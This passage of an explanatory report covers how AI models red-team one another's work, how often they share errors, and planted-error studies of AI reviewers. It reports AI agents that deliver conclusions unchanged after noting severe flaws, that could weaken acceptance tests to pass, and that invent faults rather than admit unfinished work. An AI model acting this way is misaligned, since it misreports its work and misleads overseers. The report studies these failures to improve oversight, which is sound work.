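An attacker whose only reward is for finding faults will invent some. Suppose it earns one point for each real fault it reports and loses *c* points for each false one. If a suspected fault has a probability *p* of being real, reporting it gains *p* − (1 − *p*)*c* points on average, which is positive whenever *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With *c* = 1, the attacker does best to report only faults that are more likely real than not, but with *c* = 0 it does best to report everything. Developers can create this incentive through training, and users can create something similar with an instruction such as "find at least ten problems".

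By contrast, Fei and colleagues found that agents reviewing their own reports missed or ignored flaws extremely often but rarely invented them. The 800 runs contained only three cases of invented faults, all of them borderline.

Penalizing false findings reduces the number the attacker makes up, but it also makes the attacker less likely to report unlikely problems that are worth knowing about, such as a 20% chance that a hospital will be 50 beds short. A setup can avoid this trade-off by letting the attacker report freely and having a separate checker remove false findings.

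Checking a proposed error is also easier than searching for one. Nie, Ye and colleagues tested this on mathematical proofs in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026). Their proposer reads the whole proof, then splits it into smaller and smaller parts and looks for errors in each. A validator receives the problem, the full proof and one proposed error, and labels that error not real, minor or substantial. On research-level proofs, the same model scored 0.68 when judging whole proofs and 0.90 when judging one proposed error at a time, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

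In tests, the two-step method reduced the number of wrong proofs that people had to read by 46% on average, compared with a vote among repeated judgements of the whole proof. With stronger models, it also found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics papers it reviewed. OpenAI's internal models had missed these mistakes, which human experts confirmed. The papers' main conclusions still held after the corrections.

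Nie and colleagues also give a formula for how much people must read, which works equally well for findings. Let *p* be the share of findings that are real, *r* the share of false findings that the checker rejects, and *m* the share of real findings that it rejects by mistake. For every real fault that reaches the judge, the judge has to read this many findings:

1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) / (*p*(1 − *m*))

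Suppose the attackers report 100 findings, of which 20 are real. A checker that rejects 90% of the false findings and 5% of the real ones passes on 8 false findings and 19 real ones. The judge then reads about 1.4 findings for each real fault, instead of 5. However, the checker also rejects one real fault, which could be the most important one.

*Veritas* (2026), for example, audits the automatic graders used in tests of AI agents. An auditor reads a grader's code and reports suspected defects. The system checks that the cited file and line exist and contain the code described. A second agent, the refuter, then sees only the finding and the source code, and tries to prove the finding wrong. Where possible, the system turns a surviving finding into a test case and runs it on the real grader. Of 723 findings, 715 cited real code, but only 158 survived the refuter. The auditor rarely made up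 evidence but, according to the refuter, usually misread it. Because the refuter can also be wrong, *Veritas* counts a finding as confirmed only if the test case produces the predicted score.

The checker needs sources or code, since otherwise it is only offering a second opinion. In *RECEIPT* (2026), a system that looks for security holes in websites, precision was 45% when the agent judged its own success and 100% with separate roles and several other safeguards. When Fei and colleagues gave their diagnostic system each run's code, logs and data files, it found 81% of the failures that human experts had identified. A single request to a model that saw only the transcript found 64%. (The better system also had a detailed rubric, so access to files may not explain the whole difference.)

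Some checks don't need a language model. AutoResearchClaw's software stores every number the experiments produce in a registry, which the writing agent can read but not change. If a number in the abstract or the results is not in the registry, the software rejects the paper. When Liu and colleagues switched off this check, five in ten papers passed the quality threshold instead of three in ten, but three of those five contained values that no experiment had produced.

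But a genuine number can still be useless. One AutoResearchClaw run compared eight statistical methods and got zero for every one. The paper passed the registry check because the zeros were real measurements, even though they could not answer the research question. A checker should therefore test whether a finding is true and then, separately, whether it would change the conclusion.

Checkers can also reject too many findings. *PROBE* (2026), which compares the bugs that coding agents find with those that software maintainers fix, tells its checker not to lean towards rejection. If a finding gives the wrong line number, the checker corrects the number and keeps the finding. If the checker cannot build a demonstration of the bug, it lowers its confidence in the finding but does not reject it for that reason alone. Even with a working demonstration, the checker must show that the bug can occur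 in real use before it confirms the finding.

### Who rules on the findings

The most common failure that Fei and colleagues found shows why the author should not also be the judge. In 82.5% of runs, the agent identified a severe flaw in its own work and then delivered its conclusion unchanged. One agent reported that a simple model for predicting energy use had beaten a neural network by 22.4%. It then wrote in its self-review that the neural network was almost certainly broken, which made the headline finding "uninterpretable". The abstract still opened with the 22.4% figure, although a one-line change would have fixed the comparison. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) likewise found that agents lacked the judgement to know when to act on substantive feedback.

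The author can still reply to findings and revise the plan, as long as somebody else decides whether the revision is good enough. *Between Spark and Silicon* describes an arrangement in which the agent can read the test results and submit new designs but cannot alter the acceptance criteria, so it cannot "repair" a test until its design passes. The hospital plan's author could weaken a test in the same way by redefining "enough beds" as enough on an average day. That may be a legitimate proposal, but it changes the requirement, so it needs separate approval.

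The judge also needs rules, particularly for findings that no record can settle. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, borrows them from wargaming, where umpires have faced this problem for two centuries. Early Kriegsspiel umpires used tables and dice. By the 1870s many had switched to their own judgement, because the rules were too slow. Epstein applies four methods to AI judges:

- *Rigid*: a fixed rule decides.
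- *Semi-rigid*: a rule sets the starting point, and the judge can adjust the result within limits, giving a reason.
- *Free*: the judge decides according to its own view.
- *Panel*: several judges rule separately, and the median counts.

Epstein compared ways of judging on 378 player actions from nine games of a simulated policy exercise. Players stated their odds of success, the judge turned the odds into a target number, and a 20-sided die decided the outcome. Epstein kept the die rolls fixed so only the judging could change the result. In one example, a player claimed a 60% chance and the die showed 10. Under the rulebook, the target was 9 and the roll gained 2, so the action succeeded. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, ruling freely, set a target of 12 and added nothing to the roll, so the action failed.

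When the same AI judge ruled on the same actions again, 3–6% of outcomes changed under the semi-rigid method and 14–16% under the free one. Replacing the judge with another developer's model raised the share of changed outcomes by only about 3 percentage points, a difference too small to confirm with nine games. In this test, the judge's degree of freedom mattered more than the choice of model.

Totals can hide this instability. The panel reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successes rose by only 8 because most of the changes cancelled out. Two judges of the hospital's plan could each accept ten findings but disagree about which ten. Conclusions that depended on few rulings were the least stable. One in the exercise rested on 15 rulings, and the number of games supporting it changed for every judge that ruled a second time. If a single ruling would be enough to reject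 the hospital's plan, the judge should make that ruling more than once.

Epstein also let the panel's members answer that they were not sure, but none did in 1,511 rulings. The rules for an AI judge therefore have to specify when it must abstain, not just that it may.

The experiment measured consistency and had no correct answers to compare with the rulings, so a rigid rule could be perfectly consistent and still be wrong every time. Epstein also acknowledges that results from dice games may not apply to grading AI work. The semi-rigid method still seems the best starting point for red-teaming, because it limits arbitrary rulings and allows findings that the rule's author did not foresee.

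### When to stop, and what to record

AI attackers can produce more findings than any judge can read, so the office should set a stopping rule in advance. A good rule is to stop when a fresh session with each model adds no finding that both passes the checker and affects the conclusions. The number of new findings is a poor guide, because an attacker can keep inventing faults. The attacker's severity ratings are a weak substitute for checking. In Song's data, cross-model reviewers rated more than half of their false findings as major or critical.

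The overlap between two attackers' lists gives a rough estimate of how many faults both missed, by the same method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one attacker finds 12 real faults, the other finds 10, and 8 appear on both lists. The second attacker found 8 of the first attacker's 12, or two-thirds. If its 10 faults are also two-thirds of the total, there are 15 faults. The two lists contain 14 different faults, so about one is still missing. This assumes that the attackers miss faults independently. If they tend to miss the same ones, the overlap is larger and the estimate is too low. Two sessions of the same model may produce almost identical lists because they found everything or because they miss the same faults.

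*Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a set of AI tools for research in economic theory, treats each finding as a lead that a person must follow up. It treats a claim's survival as evidence, but not proof, because the proposer and the verifier may both have accepted the same flawed step.

The office should keep a log of rejected findings. *PROBE* requires its checker to record a reason for each rejection and cite the code that supports it. A person can then reread a random sample of rejections to estimate how many real faults the checker wrongly rejects. The judge can also reopen a finding when circumstances change. New attackers should not see the log, or they will lose their temporal independence.

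### A complete setup for the hospital

Two attackers work on the bed plan, one a fresh session of the author's model and the other a model from a different developer. Both receive the plan, the spreadsheet and the code. Their brief might read:

> This plan recommends 220 beds. Find the conditions under which 220 would be too few or too many. Read the code and the data as well as the text. List the premises the plan takes from elsewhere, and give an alternative to each. For every finding, give its location, the evidence, the value at which the recommendation would change, and a way to test it. Include doubtful findings and mark them as doubtful. There is no minimum number of findings. If you find nothing, say so.

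A third attacker also receives the board's request, and reports any part of it that the plan does not answer. The checker works in a new session for each finding and can read the hospital's admissions records:

> Here is one finding, with the plan, the data and the code. Try to refute it, and run a calculation wherever one could settle the matter. Label the finding not real, minor, substantial or untestable, and cite the rows, lines of code or documents that support your label. Correct small slips such as a wrong row number. Do not reject a finding only because you cannot test it.

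The judge is the hospital's medical director, who had no part in writing the plan:

> If a substantial finding raises the number of beds needed above 220, block the plan until the author changes it. You may depart from this rule if you write down why. If a finding is untestable and could change the recommendation, rule "not sure" and name the evidence the hospital must collect. Do not change the definition of "enough beds". Give a reason for every ruling.

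Suppose the spreadsheet covers only four weeks, in which 1,120 patients arrived, or 40 a day. The author's average stay of 5 days comes from the 896 who have gone home. Both attackers notice that the code deletes the other 224. The checker restores them from the admissions records and finds they have stayed 8 days on average so far. The overall average is therefore at least (896 × 5 + 224 × 8) ÷ 1,120 = 5.6 days, and the hospital needs at least 40 × 5.6 = 224 beds. The checker labels the finding substantial, and the judge blocks the plan.

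One attacker also reports that the spreadsheet counts a transfer between wards as a new stay. The checker finds the line of code that merges such records, rejects the finding and logs the line. The other attacker warns that care homes may stop accepting frail patients. The checker cannot test a prediction, so the judge rules "not sure" and requests two years of care-home admissions data.

The author then revises the plan, and new sessions attack the revision until the stopping rule applies. This process would still miss an error that both models share. For example, if both assume that the hospital will keep treating the same illnesses in hospital beds, when many of those patients could soon recover at home, no finding about it will reach the checker or the judge.

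## How often models share the same mistakes

The hospital's setup fails when both models make the same error. How often that happens depends on how often each model is wrong and how much their errors coincide. The correlation between their errors, written ρ (rho), is 1 if both models get exactly the same things wrong and 0 if knowing where one is wrong doesn't help predict where the other is wrong.

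Suppose a plan contains 1,000 claims and the author gets 100 of them wrong. The attacker works out each answer for itself, also gets 100 wrong, and reports a claim only when its own answer differs. If the errors are independent, the attacker is wrong about 10% of the author's 100 errors, so it misses 10 of them. In general, if each model errs on a share *p* of the claims, both err on this share:

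*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, both models are wrong on 5.5% of claims, or 55 out of 1,000. The attacker now misses 55 of the author's 100 errors, although it is just as accurate as before.

A less correlated attacker is not always better. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two models with different error rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂:

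*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose the hospital switches to an attacker whose errors have a correlation of just 0.3 with the author's, but which gets 30% of claims wrong. Both models are then wrong on 7.1% of claims. The new attacker misses 71 of the 100 errors, more than the previous one did, because its lower accuracy outweighs the benefit of its greater independence.

The same arithmetic applies to two attackers working on one plan. If each misses 60% of the faults, together they miss 36% when ρ = 0 and 48% when ρ = 0.5. At ρ = 0.9 they miss 58%, so the second attacker adds almost nothing.

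Errors can also coincide because some questions are harder than others. Suppose 800 of the claims are so easy that no model gets them wrong, and each model has an even chance of getting each of the other 200 wrong. Each model makes 100 errors on average, and 50 of them coincide, which gives a correlation of 0.44. The models miss these errors by chance, so repeating the attack would still help. Researchers have to ask the same model the same question many times to tell whether it errs by chance or gets the same claims wrong every time.

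### The precedent from software

Software engineers faced this problem decades before language models. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several teams write the same program from one specification without consulting each other. A computer runs all the versions and uses the majority's output. If each of three versions fails on one input in 1,000, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

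In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). At two American universities, 27 students each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 test cases before the researchers ran it on a million more. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed together. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

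About half of the faults involved more than one program. In one case, the students had to check whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, the angle at one of the points is either zero or 180 degrees, and more than one student handled only one of those possibilities. Students at different universities still shared faults. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, and that shared faults may be more likely to survive testing. If plans behave the same way, an attacker's recall will fall from round to round even as the plan improves, because most of the remaining faults will be shared.

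Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of describing it inaccurately. They had originally concluded only that several versions may still be worth having but can be less reliable than the theory predicts.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Five agent systems produced 48 working programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the programs had the same geometry error, computing the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

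Changing the agent system reduced shared failures only slightly. Ron and colleagues compared pairs of programs in which each program failed at least once. The two programs failed on exactly the same inputs in 65% of pairs from the same system and 55% of pairs from different systems.

Majority voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. However, one very bad program accounted for more than half of the original average, and two better ones could outvote it. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs. Voting is good at removing mistakes that only one program makes, but it cannot remove those that most of them make.

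### How much author and attacker can share

An AI author and an AI attacker can have much more in common than two students do. In the table, *weights* are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it responds.

| What they share | Example | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| The same session | The author rereads its own plan | Only chance variation in what it writes next |
| The same weights, in a fresh session | The hospital opens a new chat with the same model | What the attacker reads, and chance variation |
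| The same base model, with different later training | Two companies adapt one freely available model | Skills and habits from the later training |
| The same developer | One company's large and small models | Weights and size, and perhaps some of the data |
| Overlapping training data only | Two rival companies' models | Weights, training methods and some of the data |

The measurements clearly show that two different models share fewer errors than the same model used twice. They are much less clear about how much the developer matters, so shared errors may not become steadily less common from the top of the table to the bottom.

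### Estimates and forecasts

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) is the most relevant test for numerical assumptions. It used 529 Fermi problems, which ask for quantities people can only estimate. Fifteen freely available models answered each problem about 350 times. The researchers measured errors in orders of magnitude, so an answer ten times too high had an error of 1.

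Errors in two separate answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, compared with 0.591 for answers from two different models. Asking the same model again in a fresh session therefore mostly repeated its mistakes. Averaging 30 answers from one model reduced its error by a median of only 1.7%. If the errors had been equally likely to fall on either side of the truth, the reduction would have been 74–79%.

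Mixed teams of five similarly accurate models had just 6.6% less error than teams that used only one of those models, and no mixture beat the most accurate model. Fortuna and Bertalanič found no clear sign that models from the same family had more similar errors than other pairs. All 15 models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, so a second model would often be wrong in the same direction as the first. These were small models, and more capable ones should estimate better, but their errors could still coincide.

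The correlation was even higher among forecasts by models from three leading developers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74–0.82, compared with the 0.1–0.3 it gives as typical for human forecasters. Some of this correlation is unavoidable. If two excellent forecasters both give an event a 30% chance and it happens, both have an error of 70 percentage points, although neither made a mistake. The figure therefore combines bad luck with shared misjudgement, and an attacker could correct only the misjudgement.

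### Wrong answers on tests

The largest study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), examined more than 350 models. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On Stanford University's Helm leaderboard, pairs among 71 models did so about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

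On the leaderboards, Kim and colleagues measured *error agreement*, which leaves out every question that only one model gets wrong. These percentages therefore do not mean that an attacker misses 60% of the author's errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) distinguishes error agreement from *joint failure*, which is how often both models are wrong on the questions that at least one of them gets wrong.

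Suppose at least one of two models is wrong on 100 questions, and both are wrong on 40 of them. With an error agreement of 60%, they give the same wrong answer on 24 of those 40. Their answers differ on the other 76 questions, so comparing the models would flag those and miss the remaining 24%.

Kim and colleagues also looked at what makes two models' mistakes alike. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, the rate at which they gave the same wrong answer was 6.6 percentage points higher if they had the same developer and 7.6 points higher if they had the same basic architecture. On Helm, having the same developer added only 2.2 points. Some pairs were much more alike than these averages suggest. Two of Meta's Llama models, one adapted from the other's language-only design, agreed on 97% of the questions both got wrong. A Google model and one from the company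 Writer agreed on 99.9%, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, which is closer to the judgements in a plan. They compared a sample of the ratings with human ones. For pairs of models from different companies, the differences from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. But any oddity in a human rating would make both models look wrong in the same direction, so the true correlation between their errors is probably lower.

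### Shared mistakes among more capable models

Two very accurate models agree on most questions because both are usually right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) starts from a measure that allows for this, called *error consistency*. If two models are each 90% accurate and make independent errors, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results will match on 82% by chance. If their results instead match on 91%, the error consistency is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, or half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

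Goel and colleagues refine this into a measure called CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement). CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model assigns to each option. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with the models in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

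This lowers the attacker's recall, but the number of errors that get through can still fall. Suppose author and attacker each get 20% of claims wrong, with a correlation of 0.3. The attacker misses 44% of the author's errors, and 88 errors in 1,000 claims survive. Now suppose that better models each get 5% wrong, with a correlation of 0.6. The attacker misses 62% of the errors, but only 31 survive. The office may trust a report that finds no errors more because the models are more capable, even though such a report is now weaker evidence that the author made no mistakes.

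### Several models, and how to choose them

Many shared mistakes also limit what a large panel can add. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors, φ, was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of effective votes for *k* judges:

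*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

For the nine judges, this gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would count as only 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6 votes. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of questions, and its best single member was right on 71.8%.

Attackers, however, need only one correct finding, so they don't have to vote. In Kohli's data, an average judge was wrong on about a third of the questions, but all nine were wrong on only 5.1%. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one question in 1,000, so correlation made these shared failures much more common. Even so, a checker that could recognize the right answer among the nine would have done much better than the vote.

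Knowing in advance which models make different mistakes would help. Gorbett and colleagues studied this by having 15 freely available models from five families judge whether each claim in a fixed set was true. They measured *false agreement*, the share of false claims that both models in a pair accepted.

They also tested whether a model's internal representations are more independent than its answers. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell true claims from false ones using the numbers inside each model as it reads. With one type of probe, false agreement fell from 13.3% to 9.1%. But the correlation between errors was 0.25 for the answers and 0.28 for the probes, so the models' internal readings were no more independent. The probes shared fewer errors because they made fewer errors. (The researchers trained the probes on labelled examples, which the answers did not benefit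 from, so the comparison was not entirely even.)

Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between the probes' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement barely changed, at 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With a second type of probe, it was slightly higher across families. Lower correlation had little effect because about half of the false agreement came from the *p*₁*p*₂ term in the formula for two error rates, which is the overlap that would occur even if errors were independent. False agreement varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%. The hospital would therefore learn more from testing particular pairs on its own kind of work than from checking who made the models.

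Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial test for cases where nobody knows the right answers. The hospital could ask each model separately about two opposite claims, such as "the average stay is above 5.5 days" and "the average stay is 5.5 days or less". If both models answer yes to both claims, they certainly share an error. After a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes, this test detected 30–78% of the false agreement between their answers. It cannot detect a shared error when both models consistently answer yes to the false claim and no to the true one, and the most dangerous shared errors take this form.

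Tieman and Markou propose choosing models by how they write. They compress two models' responses to the same prompt, first separately and then together. If compressing them together saves a lot of space, the responses have similar patterns. They then adjust for length and character frequency. Among 38 models, pairs with less similar patterns tended to give the same wrong answer less often on all ten sets of test questions, although the average correlation was a modest −0.22. Groups of five chosen this way gave about 10% fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups. After the researchers accounted for these patterns, differences in meaning between responses did not predict fewer shared errors. This method could be a cheap way to draw up a shortlist, but the models would still need testing on real plans.

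### What multiple-choice tests leave out

Multiple-choice and other fixed-answer tests could seriously underestimate how often attackers share a blind spot, because each question identifies the issue to consider. An attacker reading the hospital's plan has to pick out the length of stay without being prompted, and it may never consider whether patients could recover at home. Two models might both fail to raise this in their reviews, yet show no shared error on a test because both would answer correctly if asked about it.

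These tests could also overestimate how often models share mistakes. When a question has only three wrong options, two mistaken models will often choose the same one, but open-ended work allows many different errors. Tests also usually give both models the same job. An attacker has different instructions, sees the author's answer, and may be able to run code or open the admissions records. This could help it catch an error that it would have made itself if it had written the plan. But a persuasive explanation could also lead it into a mistake that it would not have made alone.

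Goel and colleagues limited their main comparison to multiple-choice questions because researchers have no reliable way to measure how similar two free-text answers are. But they also had nine models mark other models' free-text answers as right or wrong without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for the other models' accuracy. This bias extends beyond a model preferring its own text, so using a different model as the judge does not necessarily remove it.

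A similar pattern appears when models check worked solutions. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems. They measured *verifier gain*, the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. If a model solves 60% of problems, and 75% of the answers the verifier accepts are right, the gain is 15 percentage points. Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from another family. The more a verifier's own solutions resembled the answers it was checking, the more wrong answers it accepted.

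Models trained to reason at length became better at checking other model families' work but worse at checking their own. Lu and colleagues suggest that such models already look for mistakes while solving a problem, so a second look adds little. If so, a strong reasoning model that writes a plan has probably already corrected many of the errors it can see, and a fresh session of the same model will find fewer than its general ability would suggest.

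Verification helped most in mathematics and logic, where a model can often check an answer without solving the problem first. It helped less with factual knowledge, because a model that does not know a fact usually cannot recognize a wrong one. An attacker can recalculate the hospital's 220 beds from the figures in the plan, but if neither model knows how long patients really stay, only the hospital's records can show it.

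## Experiments with planted errors

Researchers compare attackers by planting errors in a finished document, giving each attacker a copy and counting how many of the errors it reports. In the hospital's plan, a researcher could change the average stay to 7 days in one paragraph and leave it at 5 in the spreadsheet. Every attacker faces the same errors, so the counts show whether a second model finds what the author's own model misses.

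Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30, but all the systems together found 93. In the seven that no system found, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Unstated assumptions are also missing from the text, so they are probably hard to find too.

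Litvak did not count false alarms, so these figures measure recall alone. The F1 score also takes precision into account:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The attacker on the flood plan had a precision of 50% and a recall of 60%, so its F1 was 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 ÷ 1.1, or about 55%. If it had found every fault but only one finding in ten had been real, its F1 would have been 18%.

### Ten ways to review the same work

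Song ran the most direct comparison of same-model and cross-model review. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 artifacts in Korean: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. In separate sessions, the same model planted five errors in each, 150 in total: one factual error, one internal contradiction, one failure to allow for real operating conditions, one gap in recovering from problems and one missing function.

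Ten kinds of attacker then reviewed every artifact three times, in 900 sessions. Four were versions of Claude reviewing its own work. The other six were GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with and without the request that had led to the artifact. A program matched the attackers' findings to the planted errors by location and keywords. The results below leave out 14 failed sessions and one set of self-reviews whose origin Song could not confirm.

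| Attacker | What it could read | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Artifact and request | 38.4% | 28.6% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Artifact only | 39.8% | 27.5% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Artifact only | 29.3% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| Claude, fresh session | Artifact only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Claude, same session | The whole conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Artifact only | 23.9% | 34.2% | 27.0% |
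| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Artifact and request | 24.9% | 30.6% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Artifact and request | 20.0% | 35.1% | 24.0% |
| Claude, fresh session as a sub-agent | Artifact and request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Claude, same session, second round | The whole conversation | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

(The F1 scores are averages over sessions, so they differ slightly from what the formula gives for the average precision and recall.)

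Every attacker did badly, and even GPT-5.4 missed about 60% of the planted errors in a typical session. Precision was probably higher than measured, because when an attacker reported a mistake that Claude had made by accident, the program counted it as a false alarm.

GPT-5.4's lead over a fresh Claude session was small enough to be chance. Only one of the nine comparisons with the fresh session was statistically significant, and it was with the repeated round, in which Claude reviewed the artifact a second time after being told that it might have missed something. Recall and precision in that round were both about five points lower than in an ordinary same-session review. Claude had been asked to concentrate on parts it had not yet mentioned, so some of the lost recall may be faults it had already reported. But if Claude had been able to find many more faults, it should have found them in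 the second round.

### What the outside model added

Comparing pairs of reviews is more useful, because an office can merge two lists of findings. One fresh Claude session and one GPT-5.4 session together found 85 of the 150 errors, or 56.7%. Two fresh Claude sessions found 64, or 42.7%. The gain of 14 percentage points was statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7 to 22 points. However, these sessions were among the better ones. Across all the combinations Song tried, mixed pairs found 45–57% of the errors and Claude pairs found 30–43%.

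The two models also tended to miss the same errors. Of the 150 planted errors, Claude found 56 and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that both found. If each model had missed errors independently of the other, both would have found about 24 of the same errors (56 × 64 ÷ 150), and the pair would have found 96 in total instead of 85. Some of this overlap arises because certain errors are hard for any attacker to find. Two fresh Claude sessions overlapped a little more than Claude and an outside model did. On average, both Claude sessions found 52% of the errors that either found, compared with 46% for Claude and GPT-5.4 and 37% for Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third attacker raised the share of errors found only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

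The second model may have helped because it was better, rather than because it was different. In the sessions behind the main result, GPT-5.4 alone found 64 errors, as many as two Claude sessions combined. On the 29 artifacts with complete data, two GPT-5.4 sessions found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a gain of 4 percentage points that was not significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash also came from a different developer, but it did no better than Claude did on Claude's own work.

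Song could not separate the two explanations because Claude wrote every artifact, so each outside model could differ from Claude in ability as well as in blind spots. Reversing the roles would help. If GPT-5.4 wrote the artifacts and a fresh GPT-5.4 session still found more errors than Claude did, ability would be the better explanation. If Claude found more, the better explanation would be that the reviewer differed from the model that wrote the artifacts.

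The scoring may also have favoured the outside models. In the first of the three runs, 20 of the 30 fresh Claude reviews were in English, while the answer key was in Korean. The scoring program matched keywords, so it could have missed correct findings from Claude and made GPT-5.4's contribution look larger.

The type of artifact seemed to matter more than the averages suggest. On code, a fresh Claude session had the highest F1, at 40.7%, against 37.2% for GPT-5.4 with the request and 29.8% without it. On tutorials, Claude scored 24.5%, while GPT-5.4 scored 42.1% with the request and 40.7% without it. All six cross-model attackers beat all four versions of Claude on tutorials, but the results for presentation scripts were mixed.

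Claude's advantage on code came from raising fewer false alarms. GPT-5.4 with the request had slightly higher recall on code (40.0% against 36.7%) but lower precision (35.6% against 46.9%). Song suggests that the model that wrote the code understands its own programming patterns better than an outside model does. About 9% of the outside models' false alarms seemed to come from unfamiliarity, and in most of those the model claimed that a real tool or feature did not exist. The comparison used only ten artifacts of each type and had no significance tests, so the reversal is tentative but worth testing further. It does fit the earlier result from *Who Verifies the Builder?*, where the model that wrote the code also did better on it. This gives the hospital a reason to keep using the same model to attack the code that prepares the spreadsheet, and to use an outside model to attack the written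 plan.

Neither model was good at finding missing functions. GPT-5.4 with the request found 21% of them and a fresh Claude session found 19%, compared with 53% and 37% of the internal contradictions.

### Telling the attacker to check

The instructions given to an attacker can matter as much as the model behind it. For *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) collected 9,900 AI reviews of 165 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Fifty-five of the papers also had a version with planted errors, with 145 errors in all. One edit changed a speed-up of 2.25 times to 2.5 times in the abstract but left the original figure in the results. Another reversed a trend that the tables plainly showed. Alharbi confirmed that a reader could detect each error from the rest of the paper.

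The two models found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review. A one-sentence instruction to check the abstract's numbers against the results, and claims about figures against the figures, raised this to 22.2%. The instruction is easy to add, so there is no reason to leave it out. Even with it, the models missed 78% of the errors, though each error contradicted something else in the same paper.

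The models were Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, both well behind the best systems of 2026, so the rates themselves are out of date. The pattern of errors is more interesting. Without the instruction and with text alone, Pixtral-Large found 36% of the altered numbers and Qwen found 1%. Neither model found any of the reversed trends. Pixtral-Large had also proposed the planted errors and later judged which reviews had found them, which may have flattered its results. (Alharbi rechecked 63 of its judgements and agreed with 92%.)

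Giving the models the papers' figures made them worse at finding errors and raised the scores they gave. Half of the reviews written from text alone described figures the model had never received. The scores were almost useless for identifying weak papers. Human reviewers gave the clearly rejected papers an average of 3.4 out of 10 and the clearly accepted ones 6.8, while the models' averages for every group were between 7.0 and 8.1. An office should therefore ignore an attacker's overall verdict on a plan and read the specific findings.

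The amount of material in one request also affects how many faults a model finds. Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026), in *When Auditors Fabricate*, planted 450 faults in 150 papers. A model found 50% of them when it received one paper at a time, but only 2.8% when it received a large batch. With the large batch, it invented faults in the style of the planted ones, including a "telepathic squirrel" that appeared in none of the papers, rather than report that it had failed to finish. A checker could have rejected that finding with a text search, but checking the model's findings would not have recovered the faults it missed.

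### Errors of its own and errors of others

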